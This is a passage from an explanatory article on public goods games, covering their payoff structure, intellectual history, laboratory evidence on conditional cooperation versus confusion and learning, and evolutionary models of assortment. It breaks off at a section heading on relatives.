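# Public goods games: what they explain about cooperation, and their limits as a model of modern societies

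## The game and the dilemma it describes

A public goods game models a group whose members can all pay towards something that benefits them all. Each member decides privately how much of their money to put into a common fund. The fund grows by a fixed factor and is then split equally among all members, including any who put nothing in. A member always ends up with more by giving nothing, whatever the others do, but if everyone gives nothing, they all end up with less than if everyone had given.

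Economists run the game in laboratories, for real money, to find out how people behave when their own interest conflicts with the group's. Evolutionary theorists use the same payoffs to work out when a habit of contributing could arise and survive in a population.

### Public goods and other goods

In economics a public good has two properties: nobody can be excluded from it, and one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. A streetlight has both. A householder who pays for one cannot stop the neighbours from seeing by it, and their seeing by it does not make it dimmer. A bowl of rice has neither property, which makes it a private good. Fish in the open sea are a common-pool resource: it is hard to keep other boats away, but every fish that one boat lands is a fish fewer for the rest. (Economists also speak of club goods, such as a film in a cinema, where the owner can turn people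 away at the door but one viewer does not use up the film.)

These categories shift with technology and law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry points out that radio broadcasts used to be a public good because a station could not easily stop anyone from tuning in, but digital technology changed that. Land is a private good largely because courts enforce the owner's right to keep people off it.

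Because no one can be excluded from a public good, people can free ride, meaning they enjoy the good without contributing to it. People can also free ride on goods that aren't public, so the game applies more widely than its name suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of a tax-funded health service. The service treats one patient at a time and could turn non-payers away, but as long as it treats everyone, each taxpayer has a reason to dodge the tax.

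### The payoff

In the standard version, the linear game, every unit contributed adds the same amount to the benefit. Each player starts with an endowment of tokens, and all choose at the same time. A player then earns:

payoff = endowment − own contribution + *m* × total contributions

The total includes the player's own contribution. The number *m* is the marginal per capita return, the amount each member receives from one unit that anyone contributes. In *Public Goods*, a survey of the early experiments, Ledyard (1993) credits Isaac, Walker and Thomas (1984) with first identifying its importance. Many authors instead describe the game by its multiplier *r*, the factor by which the fund grows before the *n* members share it equally, so *m* = *r*/*n*.

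Consider a single token. A player who contributes it gives up 1 and gets back *m*, so a player who cares only about their own earnings will hold on to it whenever *m* is below 1. The group as a whole gets back *n* times *m*, so the group gains from the contribution whenever *m* is above 1/*n*. Both hold when

1/*n* < *m* < 1

and this is the condition for a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by not cooperating although all would be better off if all cooperated. In terms of the multiplier, *r* must lie between 1 and *n*. If *m* is above 1, selfish players contribute everything and there is no conflict to study. If it is below 1/*n*, contributing just destroys money, and even a saint would keep the tokens.

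Because *r* equals *n* times *m*, changing the group size *n* also changes *r* or *m*. If *r* is fixed, each newcomer reduces everyone's share, so the fund behaves more like a good divided among the members than a public good. If *m* is fixed, newcomers take nothing from the others, as with a real public good, but each token produces a larger total return. Isaac, Walker and Thomas compared groups of four and ten, running both sizes at an *m* of 0.3 and again at 0.75. This let them compare the sizes with *m* held constant, and also with *r* held constant, by comparing groups of four at 0.75 with groups of ten at 0.3.

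### Four players with twenty tokens

If four players have 20 tokens each and the multiplier is 1.6, *m* is 0.4. When all four give everything, the fund holds 80 tokens, grows to 128 and pays each player 32. When nobody gives, each keeps 20. When three give everything and one gives nothing, the fund holds 60, grows to 96 and pays each player 24. The free rider also keeps the original 20 and ends with 44, compared with 24 for each contributor.

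The table shows what one player earns when every player gives either everything or nothing.

| Other players who give everything | Earnings from giving 20 | Earnings from giving 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

The right-hand figure is 12 higher in every row because a player who contributes all 20 tokens loses 0.6 on each, giving up 1 and getting back 0.4. Giving nothing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it earns a player more than any other choice, whatever the others do. Partial contributions earn amounts in between.

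Four players who all give nothing are also in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Anyone who switched to giving everything would drop from 20 to 8. Giving nothing is the game's only equilibrium, because in any other set of choices somebody is contributing and would gain by stopping. Dominance is a stronger condition than equilibrium. In a game where the good appears only if contributions reach some minimum, a player's best choice can depend on what the others do, and there can be several equilibria but no dominant strategy.

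In the third row, the three contributors each earn 24 despite the free rider, which is more than the 20 they would have if nobody gave. In general, contributors do better than they would if nobody gave whenever there are more than 1/*m* of them, here 2.5. A group can therefore profit from cooperating without unanimity. Each of the three is still tempted to stop, because doing so alone would raise their earnings from 24 to 36.

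With two players, the linear game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The same dilemma can arise when the good is indivisible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on public goods gives the example of a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of two people. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If only one pays, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100. If neither pays, both get zero. Each is better off not paying, whatever the other does, so the station is not built.

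This reasoning assumes that players care only about their own tokens. Suppose instead that a player in the four-person game values a token for someone else half as much as a token of their own. Contributing one token costs that player a net 0.6 tokens and gives the other three 1.2 in total, which the player values at 0.6, so they break even. Anyone who cares about the others more than that will contribute everything, even if no one else does. The prediction that people will free ride therefore depends on an assumption about motives as well as on the payoffs, and the experiments were designed to test that assumption.

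### Where the idea came from

David Hume wrote in 1739–40 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand cannot, because each will look for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others". The modern version of this problem came out of a debate about taxation. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, finds the first clear statement in English in a footnote that the economist Richard Musgrave published in 1939. Musgrave was attacking a theory that taxes are voluntary payments for public services. He argued that when many people pay for a service, anyone who pays less gains, because their share is too small to noticeably affect the service. If everyone reasons this way, the service shrinks. Earlier writers had treated people who reason this way as a "pathological group", but Musgrave assumed,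 for the sake of argument, that everyone does.

In 1954, Paul Samuelson published a mathematical theory of goods that everyone can consume in full at once. One more unit of such a good is worth providing if its total benefit to all users exceeds its cost. The condition that *m* exceed 1/*n* applies the same rule to the game, since a contributed token costs 1 and is worth *m* to each of *n* people, or *mn* in total. Samuelson usually gets credit for the two-part definition of public goods now in textbooks, which combines shared consumption with non-exclusion, but he defined them only by shared consumption. Desmarais-Tremblay shows that Musgrave was the first to combine the two, in 1969.

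Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) extended the argument from government services to any group with a common interest. A trade union's members all gain from a wage deal whether or not they pay their dues. Olson argued that the problem gets worse as groups grow, and that successful organisations often overcome it by also offering members a private benefit, such as cheap insurance from a union.

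Three years later, the biologist Garrett Hardin published the problem's most famous illustration, *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which describes herdsmen who share an open pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps nearly all of the gain, which Hardin put at almost +1, and bears only a fraction of the damage, which he put at −1 for the group. So each herdsman keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. A pasture is a common-pool resource, not a public good, but restraint works like a contribution because the herdsman gives up a gain and everybody benefits. With Hardin's numbers, though, an extra animal leaves the group barely worse off, since it brings a gain of almost 1 and a loss of 1. Ruin requires the damage from each extra animal to exceed its value by a good deal, as it presumably does once the pasture is crowded.

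Experiments came late. The Swedish economist Peter Bohm ran one in Stockholm in 1969, asking people what they would pay to see an unreleased television comedy, but he could not know what the programme was really worth to them. The psychologists Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee avoided that problem in 1977 by paying participants in cash. Ledyard calculates that cooperating in their groups of eight amounted to spending $9.50 to give every member $1.50, so *m* was about 0.16, just above the 1/8 that a social dilemma requires.

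The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames began the first systematic programme of such research at about the same time. *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?* (Marwell and Ames, 1981) reviews eleven of their experiments, most of which they conducted by telephone and post. In the basic experiment, 32 high-school students in Madison, Wisconsin, each had 225 tokens to invest. A token in the "individual exchange" earned its owner one cent. A token in the "group exchange" earned about 2.2 cents, split equally among a supposed group of eighty, so the investor's own share was less than a thirtieth of a cent. The students still put 42% of their tokens into the group exchange. Marwell and Ames had also sent a version of the experiment to a panel of experts, nearly all of them economists. Five of the six who made predictions thought theory implied contributions of zero or close to it, although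 the panel's guesses about what people would actually contribute averaged around 20%.

Marwell and Ames distinguished two hypotheses that others had conflated. The weak free-rider hypothesis is that voluntary groups provide less of a public good than would be best for them, and the strong one is that they provide practically none. A contribution rate of 42% fits the weak hypothesis and counts against the strong one. The design was flawed, however, because giving nothing was not quite a dominant strategy. Returns from the group exchange rose in steps of 2,000 tokens, and Ledyard points out that a student who believed the group was one token short of a step could earn 55 cents by contributing one. It seems unlikely that many teenagers made this calculation, but the linear payoff that Isaac, Walker and Thomas used in 1984 ruled it out, and many later experiments use the same form.

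### In the laboratory and in a population

Experimenters use the game to measure behaviour in the laboratory. In Ledyard's example, four students sit at a table, each with $5 and an envelope. They put in whatever they like, and the experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among them. Ledyard counts at least twelve design decisions in even this simple procedure, including whether the students may talk, whether contributions are public and whether the game is repeated. For each of the twelve, at least one experimenter has found a significant effect on how much people give. A contribution rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the experiment that produced it.

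In evolutionary theory, individuals don't need to make decisions. Each has a strategy, such as always contributing, and its payoff represents how many offspring it leaves or, in models of culture, how many others copy it. The theorist works out which strategy becomes more common. Suppose that in a very large population a fraction *p* always give all 20 tokens, the rest never give, and groups of four form at random. Each individual has on average 3*p* contributors among its three partners, and each contribution gives every group member 8 tokens. A contributor therefore earns 8 + 24*p* on average, while a non-contributor, who keeps its 20 tokens, earns 20 + 24*p*. Non-contributors earn 12 tokens more at every value of *p*, so contributors become rarer whether they start as 1% of the population or 99%.

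Researchers use public goods games in both experiments and evolutionary models, for different purposes. People enter an experiment with habits and expectations already formed, so their generosity does not show where those habits came from. An evolutionary model can show that a disposition to contribute could have spread, but not that people have it.

Evolutionary theorists use the game to study two questions. The question of emergence is whether contributors can increase when they are rare and most of their partners give nothing. The question of stability is whether a few free riders can do better than the rest and take over once nearly everyone contributes. In the model above, the prospects for cooperation are bad on both counts, but a small change in the rules gives the two questions different answers. Suppose every contributor destroys 6 tokens belonging to each non-contributor in the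 group, and assume for now that this costs the contributor nothing. Non-contributors now earn 20 + 6*p* on average, while contributors still earn 8 + 24*p*. The two are equal when *p* is two thirds. Above that point, contributors spread until everyone contributes, and a lone free rider then earns 26 while the others earn 32. Below it, contributors die out, and a lone contributor earns 8 while the others earn about 20. Cooperation in this population is stable once common but cannot start from a few individuals, so explaining why it lasts would not explain how it began.

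The reverse can also happen when the first few contributions are worth far more than later ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riding gives the example of a person who may gain by joining a local vigilante group where there are no police, but would rather not pay towards a police force that millions already support. In such cases, contributors do better than free riders only while contributors are rare, so the population settles into a mixture of the two.

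## What people contribute, and what their contributions show

People in public goods experiments usually begin by giving about half of their endowment, and they give less as the game goes on. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (2021), gathered 237 repeated linear games from studies published up to 2017, with 17,940 participants in groups of 2 to 100 and *m* ranging from 0.02 to 0.8. Contributions averaged 49% of the endowment in the first round and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round, which would bring them to about 27% by the tenth. They left out games in which players could talk, punish or reward, so these figures describe people who can respond to one another only by giving more or less.

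Contributions recover when the game starts again. In the experiment reported in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, contributions in three of the four treatments started just under 50%, drifted down over ten rounds, and rose in round 11, when a second block began. In the fourth treatment, where groups faced a threat of elimination, contributions stayed above 80% and showed no such jump. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* reports the same pattern in groups that went through several loan cycles. Financial contribution rates fell by 0.64% a round within a cycle and rose by 4.24% when a new one began, so a restart undid six or seven rounds of decline.

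Researchers disagree about what these patterns mean. Many economists think most people are willing to contribute as long as others do, and cut back when others give less than they expected. Their critics think many players misunderstand the game at first and give less as they learn how to earn more. If the critics are right, a contribution rate mostly measures how well a group understands the rules, rather than how much its members care about each other.

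### Doubling the return

A simpler explanation would be that people contribute because they value what others gain. This can be tested by varying *m*. In a group of four with *m* at 0.4, the others gain 2 tokens for each token a contributor loses. With *m* at 0.8 they gain 12, because someone who contributes a token loses only 0.2 and the others gain 2.4 in total. A mildly altruistic person who refuses to contribute at 0.4 should therefore often contribute at 0.8.

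In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024) tested these two values of *m* with members of the British public and Austrian students. Each person made a single decision in an anonymous group of four. Contributions averaged between 40% and 50% of the endowment at both values. With the endowment held constant, doubling *m* changed contributions by −0.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 5.0). The researchers also halved the endowment while doubling *m*, so that full cooperation paid the same amount in both conditions. Contributions then rose by 4.7 percentage points, but this change was not statistically significant either.

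The result surprised the researchers, who had first seen it in a more complicated experiment and ran the simple version, with 952 participants, to check. In earlier experiments, comparable increases in *m* had raised even first-round contributions by 17 to 30 points. But those experiments mostly involved repeated play, where contributing can also encourage others to contribute in later rounds, which is worth more when *m* is high. People who play only once don't have this reason to contribute.

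The more complicated experiment added four people to each group who benefited from the public good but could not contribute to it. In one treatment, these beneficiaries could spend money to raise *m* for everyone. In 62 of 80 groups they raised it all the way to 0.8, but the contributors in those groups gave no more than contributors in the groups where *m* was lower.

Struwe and colleagues explain the result by what people expected of others. Those who expected more gave more themselves, but doubling *m* didn't change expectations, which stayed between 39% and 49% of the endowment. This fits the idea that people try to match each other, but also the idea that they had not grasped what *m* meant for them. Struwe and colleagues reject confusion partly because participants had to answer comprehension questions correctly before playing, and only 2.8% said afterwards that they had not fully understood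 the task. The 2.8% is weak evidence, though, because people are poor judges of their own understanding. Other researchers have found that people do cooperate more when there is more to gain in one-off Prisoner's Dilemmas, where the choice is all or nothing, so playing only once can't be the whole explanation.

### Asking people for their whole plan

If people try to match each other, an ordinary contribution reflects both how willing a person is to cooperate and what that person expects the rest of the group to give. Someone who gives nothing may be selfish or may just be pessimistic. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) devised a version of the strategy method that separates the two. Each participant first chooses an ordinary contribution, then fills in a table stating what they would give if the others gave 0 tokens on average, if they gave 1, and so on up to 20. The experimenter draws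 one member of each group at random. That member gives the amount their table lists for the others' average contribution, while the others give their ordinary contributions. Everyone has a reason to take both tasks seriously, because either could affect their earnings.

About half of the participants in these experiments were conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others contribute more. About 30% were free riders, who chose to contribute nothing however much others gave. Smaller numbers followed other patterns, such as increasing their contributions as others gave more, but reducing them once others' contributions passed a certain level. Many researchers have repeated the exercise, and in a later review the average share of conditional cooperators was 62%.

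Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, describe a "self-serving bias" in the tables of conditional cooperators, who almost never plan to give more than the others and often plan to give less. This bias is enough to make cooperation decline. Suppose four people each give three quarters of the others' average contribution in the previous round. If they start at 10 tokens each, they give 7.5 in the second round, 5.6 in the third and 4.2 in the fourth, although none of them is a free rider.

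Even when players match the others' average exactly, one free rider is enough to make contributions fall. If three such players start at 10 tokens and a fourth always gives nothing, each of the three sees the others average 6.7. They give that amount in the next round, then 4.4, then 3. The three are following the same rule as in the first round, and they give less because they expect less from the others, not because they have become less cooperative.

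The explanation therefore depends on people's plans staying the same while their expectations fall. Fischbacher and Gächter tested this in 2010 by having participants fill in the table either before or after ten ordinary rounds. They found similar proportions of each type in both cases. They also asked participants in each round what they expected from the others. Together, a person's table and expectations predicted their contributions fairly well.

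But each person filled in the table only once, so Fischbacher and Gächter could not see whether anyone's plan changed. Andreozzi and his co-authors had 134 students at the University of Trento make a new plan in each of ten rounds. In this two-player game, each player could transfer 0, 50 or 100 tokens, which were tripled for the other player, and the second player could respond to the first. About two thirds of the students started as conditional cooperators. The researchers called a student stable if the student's first plan was also the one they chose most often in the last five rounds. By this measure, 77% of the free riders were stable, but only 30% of those who began by matching the other player exactly. Many of the matchers became free riders, and hardly anyone moved in the opposite direction.

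Falling expectations can't produce this change, because a plan already covers every way the other player might behave. The students may have come to see that keeping their tokens always paid more. Or they may have decided, after enough disappointments, that cooperating with anyone was not worth the trouble. In either case, the tables do not record traits that stay fixed as people play.

### Playing with computers

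In a game where a selfish player should contribute nothing, any mistake about one's own interest looks like generosity, because contributions cannot be negative. In 1995, James Andreoni tried to measure these mistakes with a game in which contributing could not help the group. Players competed for fixed prizes, and the largest went to whoever contributed least. He concluded that confusion and kindness were about equally important, although his method gave only upper and lower limits for each.

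In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002), Houser and Kurzban replaced the other group members with computers for some students. Twenty students at the University of Arizona played ten ordinary rounds in groups of four, with *m* at 0.5. Another 32 students each played with three computers and knew it. Before each round, these students saw how much the computers would give and a reminder that their own choice could not affect that amount. Their contributions could not benefit anyone else, so Houser and Kurzban attributed them to confusion.

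Students gave 52.8% of their tokens when they played with people and 28.6% when they played with computers. If they were equally confused in both games, confusion accounts for 54% of their contributions when playing with people. Contributions fell from 46% to 14% in the games with computers, but only from 62% to 51% in the games with people. Houser and Kurzban concluded that declining confusion could explain the whole decline in the games with people.

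The gap between the two conditions in their data, which is supposed to measure giving from social motives, grew from 16 points in the first round to 37 in the last. This is harder to explain, because disappointed conditional cooperators should have made the gap shrink. The evidence is weak, since there were only five human groups and they were unusually generous, but the pattern does not look like people only learning to be selfish.

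In 2016, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West used the strategy method with people playing with computers, and found about as many conditional cooperators as other researchers had found among people playing with each other. That study and a similar earlier one were small, with samples of 40 and 72, and neither compared the same person's plans for humans and computers. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports an experiment that made this comparison, with 845 participants at the University of Lausanne. Each filled in one table for a group of humans and one for computers that would contribute at random.

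| Measure | With humans | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average planned contribution | 34% | 30% |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |

A person who cooperates out of fairness and understands the game should match the contributions of human partners and contribute nothing when playing with computers. Only 7% of participants did this. Another 9% contributed nothing with either, and 65% cooperated conditionally with both.

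The format of the table may partly explain this result. Someone who sees a column of numbers from 0 to 20 beside a column of empty boxes could well assume that the boxes should contain different numbers. The experimenters tested this by filling in the boxes with zeros beforehand, so that participants had to change the entries to cooperate. Among the 64 people who saw these tables, 58% still changed them to cooperate conditionally with the computers.

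People who contribute when their partner is a computer may be reciprocating out of habit rather than confusion, even though reciprocating makes no sense there. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* makes the fair point that the same habit could also explain contributions to anonymous strangers in a one-off game, and that a researcher can't treat a choice as a considered preference when the partner is human but as a misplaced habit when the partner is a computer. This weakens the claim that the tables measure a considered wish for fairness, but it doesn't show that people are selfish.

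### Learning from a black box

Burton-Chellew and West tested how people play a public goods game when they don't know that anyone else is involved. Participants put virtual coins into a "black box" and got coins back, and the instructions described the output as partly fixed and partly down to chance. In fact they were playing an ordinary public goods game with each other, and the "chance" part was what the others contributed. According to *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2022), contributions in the original experiment started at 40% to 50% and fell to about 15% by round 16. Contributions from people who knew they were in a group fell in almost the same way. In both versions, most participants gave nothing in the final round, and about 4% gave everything.

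These participants did not know about any group, so they can't have been generous at the start or disappointed later. They were learning by trial and error. The resemblance does not prove that people in the ordinary game learn the same way, because different processes can produce similar curves. Burton-Chellew and West therefore turned to how hard the game is to learn, where the explanations make different predictions.

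A player's earnings vary for two reasons. Contributing everything costs the player up to 1 − *m* of the endowment, and the other *n* − 1 members can add up to *m*(*n* − 1). The player's influence over their own earnings is the share of this range that they control:

influence = (1 − *m*) / [(1 − *m*) + *m*(*n* − 1)]

In a group of three with *m* at 0.4, influence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or 43%. Influence drops to 11% if *m* rises to 0.8, and to 12% if the group grows to twelve while *m* stays at 0.4. When influence is low, players can hardly notice what they lose by contributing, because the others cause much larger changes in their payoffs, so they learn little by trial and error.

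Burton-Chellew and West tested all three combinations in black boxes, with 216 participants. In the groups of three with *m* at 0.4, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. In the other two settings, they were still just above 50% at the end. Burton-Chellew and West later had people play the difficult boxes for 40 rounds with computers as the hidden partners, and contributions did fall, to about 30%.

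In the 237 published games too, contributions fell faster where influence was greater, meaning in smaller groups and with a lower *m*. Generous people could also produce this pattern if they keep contributing for longer when their contributions do more good. Burton-Chellew and West tested four versions of that explanation and several measures of unfairness, but influence fitted the data better than any of them. They also found that influence mattered less in games where players could see what the others earned. This makes sense if players are learning, because anyone who can see that low contributors earn more doesn't need to work it out from their own results.

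In ten other games, *m* was above 1, so giving everything was best for both the player and the group. The 255 participants began by giving 66% of their money. Neither selfishness nor kindness can explain why they kept the other third. Spite could explain it, since a contribution also helps the others, but uncertainty about the rules seems more likely.

In *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012), Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber also compared the standard game with a low-information version that hid the game from players, but they reached a different conclusion. They found that simple learning could not generate the pattern of contributions that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators, and that mistakes do not necessarily make people look more cooperative than they are.

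### Separating earnings from other people's choices

Most experimenters show players both their earnings and the others' contributions after each round. This makes it hard to tell which of the two players are responding to, because earnings are low in the rounds when the others give little. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) separated the two. At the University of Lausanne, 616 participants played nine rounds in fixed groups of four, with *m* at 0.4. Players in some groups saw only their own earnings, while those in others saw only what the rest of their group had contributed, both, or neither.

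In groups that saw only their earnings, contributions fell from 49% to 18%, or 3.6 percentage points a round. In groups that saw only contributions, they fell from 47% to 29%, or 1.9 points a round. Contributions fell 1.5 points a round faster in groups that saw both than in groups that saw only contributions. Displaying earnings should make no difference to players who understand the game, because they can calculate their earnings from what the others gave.

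Burton-Chellew and Guérin also had everyone play one round with computers before the main game and another after it. The average contribution in these rounds fell from 41% before the game to between 27% and 35% after it, and it fell most among people who had seen their earnings. A defender of conditional cooperation might argue that seeing one's own poor earnings makes the others' free riding more annoying. The rounds with computers are some evidence against this, because annoyance with human partners wouldn't obviously carry over to machines that choose at random.

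Learning from earnings does not explain all of the decline. Contributions fell by about 1 point a round in groups that saw no information, and they fell about half as fast in groups that saw only contributions as in groups that saw only earnings. The difference between seeing contributions and seeing nothing was not statistically significant, but the no-information treatment had only 21 groups, and the confidence interval includes effects of up to about 2 points a round. The experiment therefore shows that seeing earnings affects contributions a good deal, but it is less conclusive about whether seeing other people's choices affects them at all.

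Burton-Chellew and Guérin also asked participants whether someone who wants to maximise their earnings in a single round should consider what the others contribute. The right answer is no, because contributing nothing always earns the most, but only 25% chose it. If most players believe that contributing pays only when others contribute, they will behave like conditional cooperators out of self-interest. Asked about their motives, 54% said they wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, 28% wanted to avoid unequal outcomes and 12% wanted to help the group even at their own expense. They answered after nine rounds, during which many people had become less generous, so the answers may describe their motives at the end of the game better than those at the start.

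The comprehension question seems to be an imperfect measure of confusion. Of the 153 people who answered it correctly, 105 had contributed to the computers before the main game, and 75 still did so afterwards. Either players can answer correctly without being able to apply the answer, or some people contribute to computers for reasons other than confusion.

### Telling players the answer

If confusion causes contributions, explaining the game properly should get rid of them. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told about half of their 93 participants in Munich that giving nothing would maximise their own income whatever the others did, and why. They also told these participants what would maximise the group's income, and warned that anyone who gave more than the others would earn less than them. The rest received standard instructions.

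Conditional cooperators made up 67% of the informed participants and 60% of the rest. Over ten rounds in groups of three, the informed participants gave an average of 7.5 of their 20 tokens and the others gave 9.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. Granulo and colleagues acknowledge that with so few participants, their basic comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 3.4 tokens or more. The experiment therefore can't rule out that explanation reduces contributions by a fifth or more. It does show that people who have just read that contributing will cost them money still contribute more than a third of what they have.

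Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, tried to remove confusion by requiring participants to answer ten questions about the incentives correctly before playing. Only 2.5% of participants in one experiment and 4% in the other then failed a further question, which asked how much to contribute to maximise one's own benefit if the other members had given 30 units. Participants gave significantly more to humans than to computers, and the mix of behavioural types also differed. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences drive contributions to humans, and suggested that people who contributed to computers were mainly following social norms.

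Two groups of researchers wrote to the journal to disagree. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Wang and colleagues had also used the 2016 question, which asks whether the amount a player should give depends on what others give. In the second experiment, 74% of participants got it wrong after passing the quiz. Wang and colleagues had dismissed this question as not directly relevant, but Strømland and colleagues argue that a person who understands the game should be able to answer both. The 2016 question also identifies people who wrongly think their own choice can influence the others in the same round. They add that Wang and colleagues had only 72 participants for testing whether confusion affects behaviour. In an experiment with 2,042 participants, Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström found that about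 40% misunderstood the game even after a quiz, and that these people behaved differently from the rest.

Fosgaard and Wengström, who both worked on that larger experiment, wrote the other letter, *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (2024). They object that Wang and colleagues never ran a comparison group with the usual, shorter training, so nobody can tell whether the extra questions made the difference. They also note that participants still gave substantial amounts to computers. Finally, they report that measured confusion changes when the experimenter describes the game as taking from a common fund instead of giving to it, which makes it risky to generalize from a single set of instructions.

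Wang and colleagues replied to both letters. In the subtitle of *Reply to Strømland et al.* (2024), they say that researchers should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation, and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström* has a similar subtitle. This is sound advice for designing experiments, and their critics would presumably agree. But it doesn't make results more reliable in the many published games where players had less training.

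The gap between 4% and 74% in the same group reflects the questions as much as the participants. A person can learn from ten practice questions that the answer is always zero without seeing why. But the 2016 question may overstate confusion. A player's earnings depend on what others contribute, even though the player's best choice does not, and someone reading quickly could easily mix up the two. Neither the practice questions nor the 2016 question can establish how many people contribute by mistake.

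The best evidence that some people know what they are doing comes from experiments that extended the strategy method to games with a wider range of incentives and tracked how each participant's plan changed. About a quarter of participants were strong conditional cooperators who matched others' contributions only when this raised the group's total welfare. Someone who copied the numbers in the table out of confusion, or who only wanted everyone to end up equal, would have kept matching even when contributions destroyed money. These participants seem to have followed a norm like "do your share, if it does some good". But a quarter is well below the 60% to 75% who usually count as conditional cooperators, so many of the rest could have been confused.

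### Which account explains what

The two accounts are compatible, since a group can contain both people who match others' contributions on purpose and people who have misread the rules. The table compares how well each account explains contributions on its own.

| Finding | Conditional cooperation | Confusion and learning |
|---|---|---|
| First contributions near half | Yes, if people expect about half from others | Explains why people give something, but not why about half |
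| Decline with repetition | Yes | Yes |
| Faster decline when earnings are displayed | Not without a further assumption | Yes |
| Similar plans for humans and computers | Only if matching is a habit | Yes |
| More given to humans than to computers | Yes | No |
| Contributions from people told that zero pays best | Yes | Only if they did not take it in |
| Matching only when it raises total welfare | Yes, as a social norm | No |
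| No response to a doubled *m* in a one-off game | Yes, if expectations stay the same | Yes, if people overlook *m* |

The evidence better supports learning as the explanation for the decline in contributions. Conditional cooperation can also produce a decline, but it doesn't explain why people would need to see their own earnings for this to happen, or why their contributions to computers also fall. Most of the evidence for learning comes from Burton-Chellew and a small circle of co-authors, so it calls for some caution, although Houser and Kurzban independently reached a similar conclusion. The evidence favours conditional cooperation as the explanation for the contributions that remain after the decline, since well-informed people still contribute and give more to humans than to computers.

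The learning account does not easily explain why contributions jump after a restart, since someone who has learned over ten rounds that contributing loses money will still know it in the eleventh. A restart does, however, give conditional cooperators a reason to hope that the others will try again. Brandts, Rott and Solà (2015), in *Not just like starting over*, compare it to the start of a new week or season, which can give people a sense of a new beginning. The abstract of a seminar talk, *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas*, instead attributes the jump to self-interest combined with mistaken beliefs about the payoffs. A player who thinks that contributing is profitable when enough others join in may have learned from earlier losses only that these partners were unreliable at that time, and so see a restart as another chance to profit. In fact, contributing would have cost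 the player money with any partners.

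## When contributing can spread through a population

In an evolutionary model, a strategy becomes more common, through reproduction or imitation, when it earns more than the population's average, and rarer when it earns less. The replicator equation gives the speed of the change. If a fraction *p* of a very large population contributes, then:

rate of change of *p* = *p*(1 − *p*) × (contributors' average payoff − free riders' average payoff)

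The payoff difference determines whether *p* rises or falls. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) slows the change when either strategy is rare, because there are then few people to copy or few left to switch.

In the linear game with random groups, contributors earn 1 − *m* less than free riders for each token they give, whatever the value of *p*, so they die out whenever *m* is below 1. With *m* at 0.4 and one token at stake, the ratio of contributors to free riders falls by 45% in each unit of time, and a population that starts evenly divided has about one contributor in 400 after ten units. (How long a unit lasts depends on how often people copy each other.)

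This result depends heavily on people being grouped at random. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) points out that the standard calculation treats each person's partners as a random sample of an infinite population. Real people live with relatives, deal mostly with neighbours, and can often decline to take part.

### Contributors who meet contributors

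Assortment, written ρ, measures how much more often contributors share groups with each other than they would by chance. It is the probability that a contributor's partner contributes, minus the probability that a free rider's partner does. It is 0 when groups form at random and 1 when contributors meet only contributors.

In a group of *n*, a contributor then has on average (*n* − 1)ρ more contributing partners than a free rider has, and each of them is worth *m*. The contributor also gets *m* back from their own token, which cost 1. Contributors therefore earn more than free riders if

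*m*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) > 1

With four players and *m* at 0.4, ρ must exceed 0.5 for contributing to spread. If ρ is 0.6 in the game with 20 tokens each, and only 1% of the population contributes, a contributor has about 1.8 contributing partners on average and earns 22.5 tokens, while a free rider has almost none and earns 20.1. Since *p* does not appear in the condition, the same level of assortment that lets contributors spread from 1% also protects them from free riders once they are common. This holds only if ρ stays constant as contributors spread, an assumption that modelers have to justify.

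Free riders still earn more than contributors within every mixed group, but contributors can earn more on average across groups. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) gives an example with two groups of ten and a multiplier of 5. The first group has eight contributors, who earn $3 each, and two free riders, who earn $4 each. The second has two contributors, who earn nothing, and eight free riders, who earn $1 each. Across both groups, contributors average $2.40 and free riders $1.60, because most contributors are in the higher-earning group. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

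Whether larger groups need more assortment depends on the good. If *m* stays at 0.4, a group of 40 needs a ρ of only 0.04, since each contribution now benefits 39 others. If the multiplier stays at 1.6 instead, *m* drops to 0.04 and the required ρ rises to 0.62.

### Relatives

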